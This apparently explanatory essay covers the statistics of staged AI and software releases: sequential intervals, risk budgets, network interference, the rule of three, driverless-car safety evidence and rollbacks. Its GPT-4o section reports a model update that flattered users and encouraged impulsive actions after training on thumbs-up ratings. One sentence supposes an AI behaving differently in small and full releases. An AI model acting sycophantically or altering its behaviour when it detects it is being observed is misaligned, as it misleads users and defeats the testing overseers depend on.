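Ordinary 95% intervals don't work when a team checks the data repeatedly as it accumulates. A single look has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With five evenly spaced looks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%, and with ten it is about 19%. Someone who kept looking forever would be certain to get one. Repeated looks are more dangerous when they lead to a false approval. A team that expands the release as soon as an ordinary interval looks safe will sometimes approve a harmful system because of chance variation in the data.

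Zhao and colleagues use a mixture sequential probability ratio test. It compares how well the data fit no effect with how well they fit a range of possible effects, weighted by a normal distribution with variance τ. If V is the variance of the estimated difference between the groups, the interval is the estimate plus or minus

√[ (V × (V + τ) / τ) × (−2 log α − log(V / (V + τ))) ]

With α at 5%, there is at least a 95% probability that the interval contains the true effect at every look. But the interval extends at least 3.0 standard errors on each side, compared with 1.96 for a single look, so the same precision takes about 2.4 times as much data.

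The formula also assumes that observations are independent, but one person may use an app many times. When Zhao and colleagues ignored this, the false alarm rate exceeded 5%. They corrected the variance by dividing users into ten groups and recalculating the results with each group left out in turn.

A lack of alarms may mean only that there isn't enough data yet, so the framework needs a separate rule for expanding the release. The paper compares three such rules. The first follows a fixed timetable. The second chooses the number of users needed to detect the smallest change that matters. The third, which is close to Li and colleagues' method, picks the largest stage for which the chance of exceeding a set loss is at most R. R limits the risk at each stage separately, while Li and colleagues also limit the risk over the whole release.

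Zhao and colleagues tried the rules on data from a real feature, with R at 10%. In half of the tests they added an artificial fault that changed the main measure by about 5% on average.

| Rule | Hours to detect the fault | Hours to full release without a fault | Faulty releases that exceeded the loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow timetable | 58 | 67 | 12% |
| Fast timetable | 52 | 63 | 22% |
| Enough data to detect a fault | 54 | 60 | 14% |
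| Limited risk of loss | 44 | 52 | 12% |

Every rule detected at least 97% of the faults and raised false alarms in at most 1.5% of healthy releases. The risk rule was faster than the slow timetable but no safer. Its 12% result is compatible with the 10% target, since each rule had only 200 runs.

### Why both methods stop at half

Neither algorithm gives the new system to more than half of the units. With a fixed number of units, a comparison between two groups is most precise when the groups are equal in size. If 90% have the new system, the variance of the comparison is about 2.8 times as large as at 50%, because the control group is small. At 100% there is no control group. Going beyond half therefore exposes more people to the new system and makes the comparison less precise.

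Someone still has to decide whether to take the last step, from half to everyone. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the release expanded to everyone once there were enough data for a 90% chance of detecting a 5% change. This is reasonable if each unit's outcome depends only on its own treatment, which Li and colleagues state as an assumption. If units affect each other, the last step can be the most harmful, and all the evidence for taking it comes from a release to only half.

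The congested network is a severe example of this problem. Acting lowers a unit's own failure rate by 2 percentage points but adds to the congestion for all units. The table shows a staged release on a network of 10,000 units. The second column gives the forecast of a world model that leaves out congestion. The last column gives the number of units testers would need to observe in each period, before the release and during the stage, for an 80% chance of detecting the rise in the failure rate.

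| Share acting | Predicted failure rate | Actual failure rate | Extra failures per period | Units needed per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.98% | 6.08% | 8 | 1.4 million |
| 10% | 5.8% | 6.8% | 80 | 15,000 |
| 50% | 5% | 10% | 400 | 720 |
| 100% | 4% | 14% | 800 | 220 |

A risk budget would never stop this release. At the 10% stage, it would count the new system as having prevented 20 failures, when the system had actually caused 80.

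Testers have to track failures across the whole network as well. Even then, the first stage is almost useless, because observing 1.4 million units on a network of 10,000 takes 139 periods. If a period is a week, the two measurements would take more than five years. The 10% stage is much more informative. After one period, the actual rate is about four standard errors above the model's prediction of 5.8%, which is enough to reject the model while 90% of the units are still not acting.

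That conclusion assumes that the failure rate would otherwise have stayed at 6%, but a hot month could easily add 0.8 points or hide a rise of that size. A second network without the new system would help separate the system's effect from the weather's. Adding stages between 50% and 100% also makes sense. They weaken the comparison between groups, but they make the rise across the network easier to see and could reveal congestion that begins only when 80% of units act.

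### No failures so far

An early stage will usually produce no cases of a rare and serious harm. If each trial causes harm with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n harmless trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Suppose a system takes 10 million actions a day at full use. A week at 1% of full use is 700,000 actions, and if none causes harm, the upper limit on the harm rate is about 4.3 per million actions. Full use could still cause about 43 harms a day. More generally, after a stage with no harms, a stage ten times as large could produce 30 harms without contradicting the earlier result.

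The three million harmless actions needed to show a harm rate below one in a million would take 30 days to collect at the 1% stage. One harm during that time raises the requirement to about 4.7 million actions. Testers can't restart the count after each harm, because with enough restarts almost any system will eventually produce three million harmless actions in a row.

The rule also assumes that later trials resemble earlier ones. Three million actions in a mild spring provide little evidence about a heatwave. If an AI system could tell a small release from a full one and behaved differently in each, the early count would be meaningless.

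### Driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The death rate on American roads was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they do no worse. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the same figure. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12 years to cover that distance. Measuring that death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence before release.

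A reply on an engineers' mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But a fleet of that size would already be a wide release.

Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% less common than for human drivers. Waymo adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but not for the time of day. Differences this large are hard to explain by chance or by imperfect matching.

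Waymo's driving record doesn't yet show whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Waymo writes that it has too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison, and it doesn't report fatal crashes separately. Even if there had been no deaths, the upper limit on the rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Some of Waymo's evidence about deaths therefore comes from simulation, where the results are a world model's predictions and have not yet been tested on real roads. In reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

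The comparison covers only surface streets in cities without much snow, and it combines many versions of the software. If a new version drove 5 million miles without a serious crash, that would be very little evidence of its safety, because human drivers would have had only about one over that distance. Waymo assesses each version separately before release, so the road record is evidence that this process has worked so far.

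An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found a similar but smaller effect. Over about 50 million miles up to 2024, the cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the cars had driven few miles, the crash rate was 4% higher. Success in one city is therefore only a rough guide to the next. IIHS also warns that the current crash reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion, because the researchers had to read and classify each report by hand and companies don't have to disclose their mileage.

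The study's abstract, *Rise of the machines*, gives some evidence against the worry that human drivers will become more aggressive around driverless cars, since other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into human-driven ones. But Waymo's cars were a tiny share of traffic. Human drivers in the same places drove about 222 billion miles over the study period, more than 4,000 times as many as Waymo's cars did.

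A crash rate per mile can also miss the effects of driving more miles. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. If each trip replaced one in a private car and doubled the miles driven, an 82% reduction in injury crashes per mile would become a 64% reduction per trip. That would still be a large improvement, but the extra traffic could slow everyone down, which a crash rate per mile would not show.

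### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this behavior got through a release process that included a small live trial.

The results of the standard tests and the live trial looked good. In the trial, a small number of users tried the new model, and OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how much they used it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users seemed to like it. The release began on 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By 27 April OpenAI had concluded the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on the 28th, which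 took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had researchers working on problems related to sycophancy, but none of the tests that could influence the release measured it. The live trial measured approval, which flattery tends to raise, so a trial with a hundred times as many users would probably have given the same result with a narrower interval. Training had made this worse. The update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward, so the trial partly measured the model's success at getting the kind of feedback it had learned to obtain.

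OpenAI also found that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together. A staged release of each change on its own could have missed this.

A slower release would have reached fewer people before OpenAI noticed the problem. But the small trial had not alerted OpenAI, and it's unclear whether a stage at 10% would have produced complaints as clear as those from the full release. OpenAI's main remedies address the measurements. It promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics are good. It also planned an early test phase for users who volunteer to give feedback.

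### Harm that arrives after the last stage

OpenAI noticed its problem in about three days, but many harms take longer to notice. Zhao and colleagues give an example timetable in which a new system reaches 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 100% of users on five successive days. If a fault takes three days to cause visible harm, the first cases appear on the fourth day, when half of all users have the new system. If the fault takes a month, all users will have had the system for weeks before the first cases appear.

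Each stage therefore has to last at least as long as the harm takes to appear. Qiu and colleagues cite advertising experiments in which users' behaviour took several months to settle. Five stages of three months each would take more than a year, and by then the developers might have replaced the system they were testing.

A common shortcut is to use a surrogate outcome, a short-term measure that stands in for the long-term one. Suppose that on the power network, lines that overheat within a day have a 20% chance of failing within a year, and other lines have a 5% chance. If rerouting raises the share of lines that overheat from 10% to 20%, testers can predict after one day that the failure rate over a year will rise from 6.5% to 8%.

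The estimated long-term failure rate is correct only if rerouting affects long-term failures entirely through overheating, and if overheated lines fail as often under the new policy as they did in the old records. If rerouting also wears out the switches and this adds 4 points, the true rate is 12%, not 8%. First-day measurements would not reveal the error. Qiu and colleagues note that such assumptions can be hard to verify and may not hold. Thumbs-up ratings, like overheating, are a surrogate measure. They usually indicate a good answer, but the update to GPT-4o changed that relationship.

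Developers can check a surrogate by keeping a small random group on the old system for a year or more after everyone else has switched. This reveals slow effects on individuals, but only after most people have experienced them. It doesn't reveal slow changes that affect both groups equally, such as congestion.

### What a rollback does not undo

A staged release is much safer when developers can reverse it quickly. Restoring the old version of a program is one of the easier kinds of reversal, and it still took OpenAI a day. In the earlier example of 10 million actions a day, a one-day rollback from full use could allow another 43 harms. Developers also need to keep the old system working and retain people who know how to run it, and they should practise switching back before they need to.

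Restoring the old software doesn't undo all the effects of a release. Someone who left a job on a chatbot's advice doesn't get it back when the company withdraws the model. In Qiu and colleagues' simulated delivery market, one late order can cut a customer's chance of ordering again by 30%, and a second in a row can cut it by more than half. The effect fades slowly, so a company that fixed its dispatch software overnight would keep losing orders for some time.

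A whole system can also fail to return to its earlier state after a release is reversed. In the fuel example with queues at filling stations, suppose the supplier shows the forecast to half of all people, then to everyone, sees demand settle at 36 instead of 13.3, and goes back to half. The forecast now starts from 36, which is high enough to keep the queues going, and with repeated retraining demand settles at 24. To restore the earlier state, the supplier would have to publish a forecast below 16 while actual demand was far higher. Before relying on a rollback, developers could test it by expanding the release in one region, reversing it, and checking that outcomes return to their previous level.

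A budget is a poor way to control harms that can't be reversed. Li and colleagues' cost adds up gains and losses across units, which makes sense for lost sales but much less sense if a single action could destroy the whole network. Limiting a release to 1% of actions makes such a disaster a hundred times less likely per day, but doesn't reduce the damage if one happens.

Developers can instead begin by using the world model's predictions to approve only actions that are easy to undo, and require a person's approval for the rest. As with trials of milder actions, though, the resulting record will contain little or no direct evidence about irreversible actions.
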